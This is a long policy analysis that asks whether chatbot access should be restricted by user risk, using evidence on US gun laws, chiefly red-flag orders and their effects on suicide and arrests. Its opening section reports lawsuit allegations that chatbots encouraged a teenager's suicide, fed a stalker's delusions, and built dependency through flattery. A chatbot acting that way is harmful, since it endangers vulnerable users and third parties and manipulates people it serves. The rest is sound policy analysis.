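# Restricting chatbot access by user risk: what the evidence on gun laws shows

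## What it means to restrict a chatbot by user risk

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. General chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, answer questions on almost any subject. Companion chatbots, such as the characters on Character.AI, act as friends, partners or confidants over weeks and months. The law does not clearly separate the two. According to ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*, California's statute on companion chatbots covers a system that gives humanlike responses, can sustain a relationship and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". A general chatbot may well meet all of these criteria for a user who wants it to.

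Most chatbot safety rules apply to every user. A user-level restriction instead limits a person's access because of who they are or what they have done. Conduct-based restrictions rest on what a person has recently said or done, such as threatening a former partner, while status-based restrictions rest on membership of a category, such as being under 18 or having a record of commitment to a psychiatric hospital. American law has restricted gun buyers and owners on both grounds for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

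### The harms and the lawsuits

The argument over chatbot users centres on suicide, worsening delusions, violence towards others, and dependence on the chatbot. The most publicised suicide case is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024 after confiding for months in a Character.AI companion. According to ABA Journal, court documents describe the companion as encouraging his efforts to die. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle the case on undisclosed terms. *Doe v. OpenAI*, a California suit of April 2026, concerns both delusions and violence. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions while he stalked and threatened her. Dependence is the most disputed of these harms. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a guide from a Washington technology-policy think tank, advises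 legislators to drop the "addiction" narrative.

The question is current because states have started suing. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. California and Oregon had also sued by 17 November (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*; Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

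Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states' October complaints share a primary allegation, that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The complaints also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They further allege that OpenAI built dependency through flattery and imitated emotion, and that it collected children's data without taking proper steps to identify which users were children. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for children, that it is meant for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt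 kids and lied to adults*).

A company facing these claims can make the product safer for everyone, or it can identify at-risk users and treat them differently. The allegation about children's data is a reason to do the second, because OpenAI is accused of not knowing who its users are.

### Four designs

Gun law restricts people in four main ways, and each has an actual or possible chatbot counterpart.

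1. **An order against an individual.** A red-flag order is a temporary civil court order that bars a person from having guns because a judge finds that person dangerous. Its formal name is usually extreme risk protection order, or ERPO, and UC Davis Health (2026) counts such laws in 22 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. The definition in *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* stresses that the order is individualized, risk-based and time-limited. The person it targets is the respondent. In an emergency a judge can issue a short ex parte order, which takes effect before the respondent has had a hearing. The chatbot example is *Doe v. OpenAI*. On 13 April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the ex-boyfriend's account locked until 6 May, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked,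 Judge Says* (2026) reported.

2. **A ban on a category.** The federal mental health prohibition bars gun possession by people whom a court or other authority has involuntarily committed or found mentally incompetent, among others. It follows from the record and has no set end date. Licensed dealers must consult a background check database, the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), before a sale. A chatbot version would close accounts to people with the same kind of record. That remains hypothetical, and it would require chatbot companies to consult psychiatric records that they do not hold.

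3. **A minimum age.** Federal law sets minimum ages for buying guns, and some states set higher ones. Among chatbot companies, Character.AI began in November 2025 to remove American users under 18 from open-ended chats. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Meta has barred minors from its AI chatbots as well. Such a rule depends on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, from identity documents to estimates based on a face or on behaviour.

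4. **A licence for everyone.** Some states require a purchase licence, also called a permit-to-purchase, which a buyer must obtain from the authorities before buying a gun. The starting point is reversed here: nobody may buy until the authorities have cleared them. No chatbot licence of this kind exists. The nearest live idea is a compulsory age check for every user, which ITIF puts on its list of things legislators should not do.

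A company can impose any of these kinds of restriction on its own service through its terms of use, without a hearing. Lawfare reports that in June 2025 OpenAI suspended the account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and decided not to notify the police. A legislature can set rules for everyone or for whole categories, and can give judges the power to act against individuals, as the red-flag states did. A court deals with the people and companies in the case before it. Judge Kahn had no chatbot equivalent of a red-flag statute to apply. He used a temporary restraining order, an ordinary tool of civil litigation, in a lawsuit to which the account holder was not a party.

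How far a restriction reaches also depends on who imposes it. A company's ban applies only to its own product, so the person can open an account with a competitor. This is called displacement, in which a restricted person switches to another product, supplier or method and some or all of the harm still occurs.

### Restricting the user or changing the product

Two model bills show the difference between restricting users and changing the product for everyone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's bill, EPIC (2026), would limit the use of personal data so that chatbots are less able to employ manipulative companion-like features with anybody, and would require clear notice that the chatbot is not human. *Model Legislation*, from the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank, would instead "age restrict AI companions entirely out of childhood", which excludes minors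 but can leave the product unchanged. Gun laws also take both approaches, since a ban on high-capacity magazines applies to every owner and a red-flag order applies to one.

Some measures mix the two approaches. OpenAI gives teenagers a version of ChatGPT with extra safeguards against content on self-harm, violence and eating disorders, so they keep their access but get a different product. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. According to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, it would have kept chatbots from under-18s unless the company could ensure that the chatbot was incapable of harmful conversations. The laws that New York and California did pass rely more on product changes, such as disclosure and crisis protocols.

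A large advantage of changing the product is that nobody has to identify the dangerous or endangered users. Restricting individual users always requires identifying them, and some of the people flagged would never have caused or suffered the harm. The number of these false positives depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the harm is among everyone screened. When the harm is rare, even a careful screen wrongly flags many people. But a product change burdens millions of users who were never at risk, and may still be too weak for the few who are.

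### Why gun law, and where the comparison fails

Gun law is worth studying here because American states have tried all four designs, at different times and in different combinations, and researchers can use death records to look for effects. Gun laws and chatbot restrictions also both require somebody to judge in advance who is likely to do harm, act on that judgement, and answer for the mistakes.

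The comparison has two obvious limits. First, a chatbot is not a lethal object. Guns have a very high case fatality rate, the share of suicide attempts by a given method that end in death, so taking away a gun can save a life even if the person's state of mind does not change. A chatbot can deepen despair, confirm a delusion or supply information, but death or injury still requires some other means, which in Setzer's case was his stepfather's pistol. Cutting off a chatbot can therefore work only by changing what the person believes, feels, knows or plans. Second, a restriction may take away something useful, which is easy to overlook when comparing chatbots to guns.

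The second limit is constitutional. Judges assess gun laws under the Second Amendment, mainly by comparing them with the history of firearm regulation. They assess speech restrictions under the First Amendment, largely by how narrowly the government has drawn them. A court's approval of a red-flag law therefore settles little about whether a chatbot ban would be constitutional. *Same old playbook, new target*, from the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, argues that the First Amendment covers both making and using chatbots. In *Doe*, OpenAI's lawyers cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law keeping registered sex offenders off social media.

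In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, law professor Volokh (2026) agrees that the order raised serious First Amendment concerns, especially because the court had not heard from the user. Volokh allows that an emergency order might be justifiable where a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously mentally unwell. In Volokh's view, OpenAI's own decision to suspend the account raises no such concerns, because the First Amendment restrains government. Suspension by the company, the quickest and least supervised kind of restriction, therefore faces the fewest constitutional limits.

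### How RAND grades the evidence on gun laws

The best guide to the effects of gun laws is *The Science of Gun Policy*, a review by the American research organisation RAND. The fifth and final scheduled edition (RAND, 2026), released on 29 January 2026, draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first, and covers 18 types of policy. The fourth edition, by Jose, Morral and colleagues, puts minimum ages in its part on who may legally own, purchase or possess firearms. Such laws are the equivalent of user-level restrictions on a chatbot.

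The RAND team leaves out studies that show only a correlation, such as a finding that states with a certain law had fewer gun suicides in a given year, because many other differences between states could explain it. The team then grades the remaining evidence separately for each combination of law and outcome. The grading scale comes from the first edition, *The Science of Gun Policy* (2018), and the fifth edition uses the same labels.

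| Grade | What the research must contain |
|---|---|
| No studies | Nothing that meets the inclusion criteria |
| Inconclusive | Equally rigorous studies that disagree, or a single study with only uncertain or suggestive results |
| Limited | At least one study without serious flaws that finds a significant effect, even if others are uncertain |
| Moderate | Two or more studies with significant effects in the same direction, and no contradiction from studies of equal or better method |
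| Supportive | Three or more studies pointing the same way from at least two independent data sets, or one rigorous experiment |

A statistically "significant" result is one so large that chance alone would rarely produce it. The grades rank the strength of the research, not the size of the effect, so a law with limited evidence may save more lives than one with supportive evidence. The grades are also relative to other gun research. According to the first edition, the evidence for even its best-supported findings is far weaker than the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

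A limited grade deserves particular caution because it can rest on a single study. Schell, Smart and Morral, who work on the RAND project, found in *Suggestions for Estimating the Effects of State Gun Policies* (2022) that many results from the best studies in the field came from methods that produce too many false positives or have too little statistical power to show an effect's true size. They advise researchers to treat a study of a single state's law as exploratory.

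Part of the difficulty is that most gun laws affect few people. A rule about who may buy a new gun doesn't affect the guns already in private hands, which a 2014 estimate put at between 200 million and 300 million. Suppose a state has 1,000 gun deaths a year. Chance alone will typically move that total by about 32 in either direction (the square root of 1,000), so a law that prevents ten deaths a year can't be detected in any one year's figures. Effects of that size still matter, because a 1 per cent cut in homicides would save more than 1,500 lives nationwide over a decade, according to the 2018 edition.

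Because other things also change while a law takes effect, researchers usually compare the trend in a state that adopts a law with the trend in states that do not, and attribute the difference to the law. This method fails if the adopting state also hired more police that year, passed several gun laws together, or acted because violence had just peaked and was about to fall anyway. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) reports that the estimated changes in gun deaths after individual policies were often small and uncertain.

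Comparing states with different gun laws is also difficult because guns cross borders. *Spillovers and Effect Attenuation in Firearm Policy Research in the United States* (Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy, 2025) cites a study in which an average of 33 per cent of the crime guns that investigators traced in a state between 2010 and 2019 had come from another state. When buyers can avoid a law by driving to a neighbouring state, the law looks less effective than it would be if every state adopted it. Similarly, if a single company or state restricts a chatbot while users can still turn to alternatives, measurements may understate what a universal restriction would achieve.

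## Red-flag gun orders and suicide

Red-flag orders are the closest equivalent in gun law to restricting a chatbot user based on conduct, and most research on their effects concerns suicide. The orders probably prevent some suicides, but the number is far less certain. The best-known estimates rest on a calculation about unobserved suicide attempts, and studies of whole states and counties disagree.

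### Why removing a gun can save a life

About nine in ten people survive a suicide attempt by a method other than a gun, but only about one in ten survive an attempt with a gun. The large majority of survivors do not later die by suicide. So a person who would have used a gun, but can't because the police are holding it, has a good chance of surviving the crisis even if they attempt suicide another way.

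Guns are involved in about 5 per cent of American suicide attempts but about 52 per cent of suicide deaths, according to *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States*, a 2024 study by Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues. Suicide rates also tend to be higher in states where more households own guns. According to RAND, differences in household gun ownership are associated with 60 per cent of the variation in suicide rates between states, although Alaska and Colorado have considerably higher rates than states with similar levels of ownership.

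Critics object that a red-flag order does nothing about the reasons a person wants to die. Swanson and colleagues accept this but argue that the order buys time for treatment. In Connecticut, police took 55 per cent of respondents to a hospital emergency department. That is good for the respondents, but it makes the effect of removing guns harder to isolate, because a survivor may have been saved by the missing gun, the treatment, or both.

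### Estimating the deaths averted

The obvious test would compare suicides among people subject to a red-flag order with suicides among similar gun owners who never faced one. As of 2024 nobody had published such a comparison, according to *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders* (Miller, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A fair comparison group is hard to find because judges issue these orders against people in crisis.

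Swanson and colleagues matched 4,583 respondents in California, Connecticut, Maryland and Washington to death records, following each person for about two years on average. Forty-five had died by suicide, 20 with a gun and 25 by other methods. That is about one in 100, or roughly thirty times the national suicide rate over the same length of time, so the courts were at least reaching a group at very high risk.

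The calculation then has four steps.

1. **Infer the attempts.** Dividing deaths by the case fatality rate gives the number of attempts that probably lay behind them. At 90 per cent lethality, the 20 gun deaths imply about 22 attempts. The 25 other deaths, at an average lethality of about 3 per cent, imply about 794 attempts.
2. **Imagine the same attempts without the orders.** The researchers assumed that 39 per cent of the 794 attempts, or about 310, would have involved a gun if the respondents had still had access to one.
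3. **Count the extra deaths.** Each of those 310 attempts would have had a 90 per cent chance of killing the person instead of a 3 per cent chance. The number of deaths averted is therefore 0.39 × 794 × (0.90 − 0.03), or about 269.
4. **Divide.** 4,583 orders for 269 deaths averted is one death averted for every 17 orders.

The original petition recorded a concern about suicide in 2,850 of the cases. The same method gives 214 deaths averted in that group, or one for every 13 orders. By subtraction, the other 1,733 orders averted about 55 deaths, or one for every 32. It makes sense that orders sought mainly because of threats to other people would prevent fewer suicides.

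The calculation assumes that every respondent who would have attempted suicide with a gun still attempted it by another method. The estimate therefore accounts for people switching methods, and all the lives it counts as saved come from the lower lethality of the methods they switched to. Because it depends on this difference in lethality, the calculation has no direct equivalent for chatbots.

### How often gun owners would have used a gun

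The 39 per cent figure is important, but Swanson and other researchers derived it indirectly. In an earlier study of Connecticut, they estimated it from the relationship between gun ownership and suicide methods across states. Miller and colleagues point out that the ownership survey used for this estimate was not representative at state level.

Miller and colleagues had better data, with records on more than 25 million Californian adults that showed who had lawfully acquired a handgun and who had later died by suicide. Among male handgun owners who died by suicide, 88 per cent had used a gun. But most attempts by other methods are not fatal, so the deaths greatly overstate how often these men chose a gun. From the 1,019 deaths, Miller and colleagues estimated that there had been 3,531 attempts, about 28 per cent of them with a gun. Among men who did not own handguns, the share was about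 4 per cent.

If 28 per cent replaces 39, the four-state calculation becomes 0.28 × 794 × 0.87, or about 193 deaths averted, one for every 24 orders (the study's text gives 24 and its abstract gives 23). The table shows the same formula with two other figures from the literature.

| Share of attempts assumed to involve a gun | Where the figure comes from | Deaths averted | Orders per death averted |
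|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A national estimate for people in gun-owning households, by the Harvard researcher David Hemenway | 138 | 33 |
| 28% | Miller and colleagues, for male handgun owners in California | 193 | 24 |
| 39% | The earlier Connecticut study, from state-level data | 269 | 17 |
| 70% | The assumption behind the Connecticut study's headline result | 483 | 9 |

The last row concerns the claim, often made in support of these laws, that one order in ten saves a life. The Connecticut study covered 762 respondents, 21 of whom died by suicide, and its headline estimate assumed that 70 per cent of their attempts would otherwise have involved a gun. Miller and colleagues could find no clear reason for choosing 70 per cent. Using 28 per cent instead, they estimated that one death was averted for every 22 orders.

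The 28 per cent is also open to dispute. It describes registered voters who lawfully owned handguns, and California did not routinely record transfers of rifles and shotguns until 2014. Red-flag respondents may be more likely than other owners to choose a gun if they attempt suicide, since a gun is usually what alarmed someone enough to go to court. That would make the true share higher. But Miller's figure comes from individual gun owners, so one in 24 is a better central estimate than one in 17.

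### Weak points in the calculation

The figure of 794 attempts is a bigger problem than the choice between 28 and 39 per cent, because Swanson and colleagues inferred it from 25 deaths rather than observing the attempts. A few of those deaths account for most of the total. Some methods kill only about one in 100 people who use them, so a single death by such a method counts as about 100 attempts. In the Connecticut data, three of the 21 deaths account for 157 of the 187 inferred attempts.

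Oddly, an extra suicide among respondents can make the orders look more effective in this calculation. If one more respondent in the four states had died by one of these rarely fatal methods, the calculation would add 100 attempts, assign 39 of them to guns, and count about 35 more deaths as averted. The estimate would change from one death averted for every 17 orders to one for every 15.

The mix of methods among a small number of deaths also varies by chance. The non-gun deaths in the Connecticut study implied an average lethality of about 8 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent in the four-state study. If the 25 non-gun deaths in the four-state study had the same mix as those in Connecticut, they would imply about 300 attempts instead of 794. The estimate would then be one death averted for every 48 orders under the 39 per cent assumption and one for every 67 under the 28 per cent assumption.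 Swanson and colleagues could not calculate a confidence interval, which would have shown how much their estimate might vary by chance. The usual range of 17 to 24 orders per death averted reflects only the disagreement about how often people would have used a gun.

The 39 per cent version also implies that the orders reduced suicides among the respondents by about 85 per cent, from a predicted 315 to the 45 that occurred. Few suicide prevention measures have an effect nearly that large. It is possible here because removing a gun restricts access to the most lethal method, but the size of the effect is a reason to suspect that 794 is too high.

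Two further assumptions could bias the estimate in either direction. The first is that an order changes the method but not the number of attempts. If orders lead people to treatment and some never attempt suicide, the calculation understates the benefit, as Swanson and colleagues note. If losing their guns to the police makes some respondents more desperate, it overstates the benefit.

The second is that respondents had guns before the order and lost them because of it. Not every order led police to remove a gun, and 20 respondents still died by gun suicide. Eight died while an order was active, so they had either kept a gun or got another. The other 12 died after becoming eligible to have their guns back. Most orders last no more than a year, and Swanson and colleagues suggest assessing a person's risk again before an order expires.

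The same deaths provide a rough check that does not depend on inferred attempts. Guns accounted for 44 per cent of the suicides among respondents, compared with about 70 per cent of suicides among men in the five states with the highest gun ownership. Since nearly all the respondents who died were men, and presumably most had owned guns, the lower share suggests that the orders kept some of them from using a gun. The comparison does not show how many would have died without the orders, and gun owners in crisis in California may differ from men in Alabama or Montana in other ways.

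Adams raises a more basic objection in *The Impact of Extreme Risk Protection Orders on Homicide and Suicide*, a 2023 paper from the University of Wyoming's Firearms Research Center. Adams correctly argues that without a control group, results of this kind depend entirely on what the researchers assume would have happened otherwise. The mechanism is well supported, and the calculation shows what would follow from it under reasonable assumptions, but it does not measure the law's effect.

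### Studies of whole states and counties

Population studies compare actual deaths in places with and without red-flag laws. Their main weakness is that only a tiny share of a state's residents are ever subject to an order, so any effect on those people is hard to detect in statewide death rates.

#### Connecticut and Indiana

Connecticut and Indiana passed the earliest laws, in 1999 and 2005, and so have the longest records. In a 2018 paper, Aaron Kivisto and Peter Phalen compared each state with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states whose suicide trend before the law closely matched that state's. Indiana had 7.5 per cent fewer gun suicides than its synthetic control over the ten years after its law passed. Connecticut had 1.6 per cent fewer, which could easily be chance.

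Connecticut used its law much more after the Virginia Tech shooting of 2007, and Kivisto and Phalen found a 13.7 per cent fall in firearm suicides when they counted from that point. The later starting date is sensible if few people received orders before it. But it also gave the researchers a second chance to find an effect, so the first Connecticut result deserves at least as much attention.

Adams reached a different conclusion using data from 1980 to 2018 and a newer version of the same technique that can pool several states. The estimates for both gun suicide and total suicide were close to zero and not statistically significant. But the data cover only three years after California's law took effect and one year after Washington's, so, as Adams acknowledges, Indiana and Connecticut dominate the results. The two studies relied on largely the same two states and disagreed because they built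 their comparisons differently, and a third study of those states would probably not settle the matter.

#### San Diego

All of California has had a red-flag law since 2016, but San Diego County used it far more than any other county because San Diego's city attorney promoted it. *Firearm Violence Following the Implementation of California’s Gun Violence Restraining Order Law* (Pear, Wintemute and colleagues, 2022) compared the county with a weighted average of Californian counties that had issued few or no orders. The law had no detectable effect on gun self-harm, including nonfatal injuries. From 2016 to 2019 the rate was 5.23 per 100,000 residents a year in San Diego and 5.10 in the comparison counties.

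Swanson and colleagues reply that this is unsurprising, because San Diego issued only 355 orders in four years. They estimate that one death is averted for every 17 to 24 orders, so 355 orders would avert between 15 and 21 deaths. San Diego had 696 gun self-harm injuries and deaths in that period, so the expected fall is only 2 or 3 per cent. Pear and colleagues found a gap at least as large, 3 per cent, in the opposite direction and attributed it to chance.

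Even 2 or 3 per cent is generous, because more than 250 of the 355 respondents received their orders in 2019, the final year, which left little time for any benefit to appear. The San Diego study therefore can't distinguish a law that works as well as Swanson and colleagues believe from one that does nothing. Pear and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. They also allow that the law may have had no effect, perhaps because the orders went to the wrong people or police did not recover all the guns.

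#### Four states in 2018 to 2020

In the most favourable population study, *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US* (JAMA Health Forum, January 2026), Brown, Kaplan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of red-flag laws from that of other gun laws passed around the same time. They compared counties in Massachusetts, New Jersey, New Mexico and Rhode Island with counties in eight states that passed no gun laws from 2016 to 2022. The first four states each passed a red-flag law between 2018 and 2020 and no other gun law in the same year or the next.

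In the first year after the laws passed, the four states had 3.79 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 people than expected (95 per cent confidence interval 0.83 to 6.74). Across the states' 17.8 million residents, that is about 675 fewer deaths. Suicides by other methods did not rise significantly.

The design is careful, but the size of the result is hard to believe. The gun suicide rate in the four states' counties averaged 2.1 per 100,000 over the study period. For the laws to have prevented another 3.79 per 100,000, the rate would have had to nearly triple in a single year without them. At a rate of 2.1, the four states would have had about 370 gun suicides a year in total, fewer than the 675 that the laws are estimated to have prevented.

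The number of orders also seems too small to explain 675 averted deaths. If one death is averted for every 17 to 24 orders, averting 675 would take between 11,000 and 16,000 orders. Swanson and colleagues found 4,583 in four other states over several years. A law might also work indirectly, for example by prompting families to lock guns away without going to court, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

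The effect also appears only in the first year after the laws passed. Brown and colleagues found almost no change in the year of passage and no significant change in the second, third or fourth year afterwards. They reasonably restrict their conclusions to the first year because the four states later passed other gun laws. But one would not expect a benefit to appear suddenly and then fade while courts are becoming more familiar with the law. The study is better evidence that the laws did not increase gun suicides than that they prevented 675.

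A second study from early 2026, Rochford and Ashok's *Extreme risk protection orders and firearm violence*, includes two of the same states. It examined shootings that caused injury or death, state by state, up to 2021. Rochford and Ashok found that shootings fell in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, but the falls were mostly in non-fatal assaults and not in suicides. They found no change in Florida, Oregon, Vermont or Washington. Their data come from the Gun Violence Archive, which relies heavily on media and police reports and probably misses many suicides, so the study is only a weak check on Brown and colleagues' result.

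#### Californian handgun owners

Studying only gun owners reduces dilution. The working paper *Extreme risk protection order policies and suicide risk among handgun owners* does this with an extended version of the Californian records that Miller and colleagues used, covering over 38 million registered voters from 2004 to 2021. The estimated effect is 4.2 fewer suicides per 100,000 handgun owners. The confidence interval runs from 9.7 fewer to 1.25 more, so the result is consistent with a useful reduction, no effect or a slight increase.

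The estimate covers suicide by any method, so it already accounts for people who switch from guns to other methods. But few handgun owners receive an order, and the paper warns against reading the result as evidence that orders fail those who do. It adds that suicide risk among owners stayed fairly stable even as courts issued more orders. If orders had a large effect on total suicide, that risk would probably have fallen.

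### Whether people switch to other methods

Some respondents do die by other methods, as 25 did in the four-state study. The policy question is whether such deaths cancel out the gun deaths that an order prevents.

The lethality figures make it unlikely that switching to other methods would cancel out all the lives saved. If 100 people who would have used a gun all switched, perhaps ten or fewer would die, compared with about 90 if they had used the gun. For the law to save nobody, the people who switched would have to choose unusually lethal methods or try repeatedly. Adams cites work by the criminologist Gary Kleck arguing that some other methods can be as lethal as guns. This is a fair objection to treating guns as uniquely lethal, but it would weaken the case substantially only if most people switched to those methods.

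The population evidence is more mixed. Adams reports that Kivisto and Phalen found a fall in gun suicides in both Indiana and Connecticut, but that a rise in suicides by other methods offset the fall in Indiana, while total suicides fell in Connecticut. *The impact of gun violence restraining order laws in the U.S.* (Saadi, Choi and colleagues, 2020) found 2.4 per cent fewer gun suicides among older adults in states with these laws and no link with suicides by other methods. Only Connecticut and Indiana had such laws for more than one year of the period it covered, so the two studies rely partly on the same evidence.

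Brown and colleagues report no measurable switching to other methods, but their study could easily have missed it. They estimate 2.45 fewer deaths per 100,000 by other methods in the first year, with an interval that extends to 1.93 more. In a population of 17.8 million, that upper limit is about 340 additional deaths, half of the 675 they say the laws prevented. In the fourth year they found a significant rise of 8.08 per 100,000, which exceeds the average rate of 6.7 for all non-gun suicides in these counties. Other gun laws had taken effect by then, and the rise is about as implausible as the fall in gun suicides, so neither should carry much weight.

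Total suicides are a better outcome to study than gun suicides, because a law that only changes how people die has not achieved its purpose. Brown and colleagues describe one well-controlled study, by Gu, Greenwood and colleagues in 2025, that did find fewer total suicides in states that let a broad group seek orders, including relatives and clinicians as well as police. This may be because relatives notice crises that the police never hear about.

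### RAND's rating

In 2020, RAND rated the evidence on red-flag laws inconclusive (*Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information*, 2020). RAND's 2026 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy* finds limited evidence that these laws reduce both gun suicides and total suicides, as Napoletano (2026) reports in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*. The rating for total suicides matters more because it suggests that switching to other methods did not cancel out the benefit.

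The review covers studies published through 2024, so it omits the January 2026 results. Those results should not change the rating much, given the problems with the 675 figure. "Limited" seems about right, because the mechanism is strong, but the estimates for individual respondents are encouraging but fragile, and the population studies are mostly too weak to confirm or refute them. A reasonable guess is that one order in several dozen prevents a suicide, though the true rate could be much higher or lower.

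RAND gives higher grades to some laws that do not require anyone to identify the person at risk. According to Napoletano, there is moderate evidence that waiting periods, which delay every buyer, reduce gun suicides, and supportive evidence that safe-storage laws reduce them among children and adolescents. Part of the difference in grades arises because a law's effect is easier to detect when it applies to many people. But these laws also have a practical advantage, because a red-flag order can help only someone already recognised as being in danger, and many people who die by suicide never come to a court's attention. *It's Hard To Predict Who Will Be Suicidal* (Pattani, 2026) reports that some mental health experts prefer broad protections for this reason.

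## Red-flag gun orders: violence and due process

Most states passed their red-flag laws in response to mass shootings, but researchers know less about the orders' effect on violence towards others than about their effect on suicide. The orders take a constitutional right from people who may have committed no crime, so their fairness depends heavily on the procedure.

### The procedure

States differ in the details, but most follow the same sequence.

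1. **Petition.** A petitioner files a statement with a civil court explaining why the respondent is dangerous. The police can do this in nearly every state with such a law. In Florida, Indiana, New Mexico and Rhode Island nobody else can, according to Everytown's *Extreme Risk Laws Save Lives*, a guide from a gun-control advocacy group. Many other states add relatives and household members, and California also lets employers, co-workers and teachers petition.
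2. **Ex parte order.** A judge decides whether to disarm the respondent at once, usually on the petitioner's account alone. The burden of proof is light, and in California and Florida the judge needs only "reasonable cause". The order lasts up to 7 days in Maryland, 21 in California and 30 in Oregon.
3. **Hearing.** Before the ex parte order runs out, the court holds a hearing that the respondent may attend with a lawyer. The petitioner must now meet a higher standard. Most of the ten states that Rochford and Ashok compared require clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the danger must be highly probable. Washington and Massachusetts require only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the danger is more likely than not.
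4. **Final order.** If the petitioner succeeds, the order usually lasts up to a year. Vermont's limit is six months. California has allowed up to five years since September 2020, and Delaware raised its limit from one year to five in 2025, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics.
5. **Return or renewal.** When an order expires, the respondent can usually recover the guns unless the court renews it. NRA-ILA (2022), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, points out that Californian courts can renew orders indefinitely. In Indiana the respondent has to ask the court for the guns, and must wait 180 days to do so.

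The hearing is the respondent's main protection, but few respondents have a lawyer at it. Pear, Schleimer and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced incidence of arrest following an extreme risk protection order*, read the court files of 498 Californian cases that reached a hearing. The petitioner had a lawyer in 376 of them and the respondent in 79. Colorado and Maine provide respondents with a lawyer (Pear, Knoepke and colleagues, 2026, *Perceived consequences of extreme risk protection orders*), but most states leave them to find and pay for their own.

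Approval rates also vary by state. Barnard, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme risk protection order use in six US states*, examined 6,634 petitions filed up to June 2020. Florida's judges granted 98 per cent of ex parte requests and 94 per cent of final orders, compared with 72 and 67 per cent in Maryland. Florida's higher rates could mean that its police bring only strong cases or that its judges rarely question them. A third of Maryland's full hearings ended without a final order, which gives a rough upper limit on how often the first decision was wrong. Some of those cases probably failed for other reasons, such as the petitioner not turning up.

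### Who petitions, and where

Police filed all 1,407 of the Connecticut petitions that Barnard and colleagues examined, because only police and prosecutors could file there at the time. Police also filed 97.6 per cent of petitions in California, even though relatives could file there. One likely reason is that 66 per cent of Californian adults had not heard of the law in 2020. In Maryland, by contrast, police filed 57 per cent of petitions and intimate partners filed 32 per cent.

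Everytown counts 84,003 red-flag petitions between 1999 and 2025, 98 per cent of them since the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. The total includes petitions that judges refused and omits recent years for a few states. Rates in 2025 ranged from 0.3 petitions per 100,000 people in Hawaii to 6.4 in California, 16.3 in Florida and 28.5 in New York. Differences in danger can't explain a gap that wide. Petitions in New York rose from 342 in 2021 to 5,605 in 2025, probably mainly because Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state police in May 2022 to petition whenever they had probable cause to believe someone was a threat.

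Use is also uneven within states. Of the 679 Californian respondents in the arrest study, 321 came from San Diego County. Julie Ward and colleagues examined more than 8,600 petitions from 65 Florida counties and found that use varied between them, according to Vanderbilt University's *New study finds Florida's extreme risk firearm law applied differently across counties* (2026). In Colorado, police are less likely to petition in counties that have declared themselves "Second Amendment sanctuaries", and judges there are less likely to grant emergency orders.

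The evidence on race is mixed. Black people made up 9.9 per cent of respondents in California and 6.5 per cent of its population, but 2.5 per cent of respondents in Connecticut and 12.9 per cent of its population. Barnard and colleagues caution against inferring bias directly from these figures, because gun ownership and the risk of gun injury also differ between groups. In the arrest study, Black and white respondents had similar arrest rates before their orders (0.055 and 0.051 a month), so police do not seem to have sought orders against Black Californians on much weaker grounds, though arrest records reflect policing as well as behaviour. Under-use of the orders can also be unfair. In a Californian survey, 64 per cent of Black adults said they would petition if a relative showed signs of violence, compared with at least 73 per cent in every other group, partly because Black adults trusted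 the system less.

### Arrests before, during and after an order

The arrest study followed Californians whose orders began between 2016 and 2019. Pear and colleagues compared each person's arrest rate in the six months before the order with the rate while it was in force (about ten months on average) and in the six months after it ended. A ratio of 0.45 means the arrest rate was 45 per cent of the rate before the order.

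| Arrests for | During the order | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Violence | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Any gun offence | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Gun violence | 0.20 | 0.37 |

All of these falls are statistically significant, although only two respondents were arrested for gun violence in the six months after their orders. More importantly, the study had no comparison group. Petitioners go to court when a person's behaviour is at its worst, and it tends to improve from that point anyway, a pattern known as regression to the mean. Pear and colleagues left out the nine days around the order, which removes the crisis itself but not the bad months before it. They acknowledge that risk may have declined after the crisis without the order, and that earlier research gives little indication of how fast. UC Davis Health's press release on the study lists other limitations but omits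 this one.

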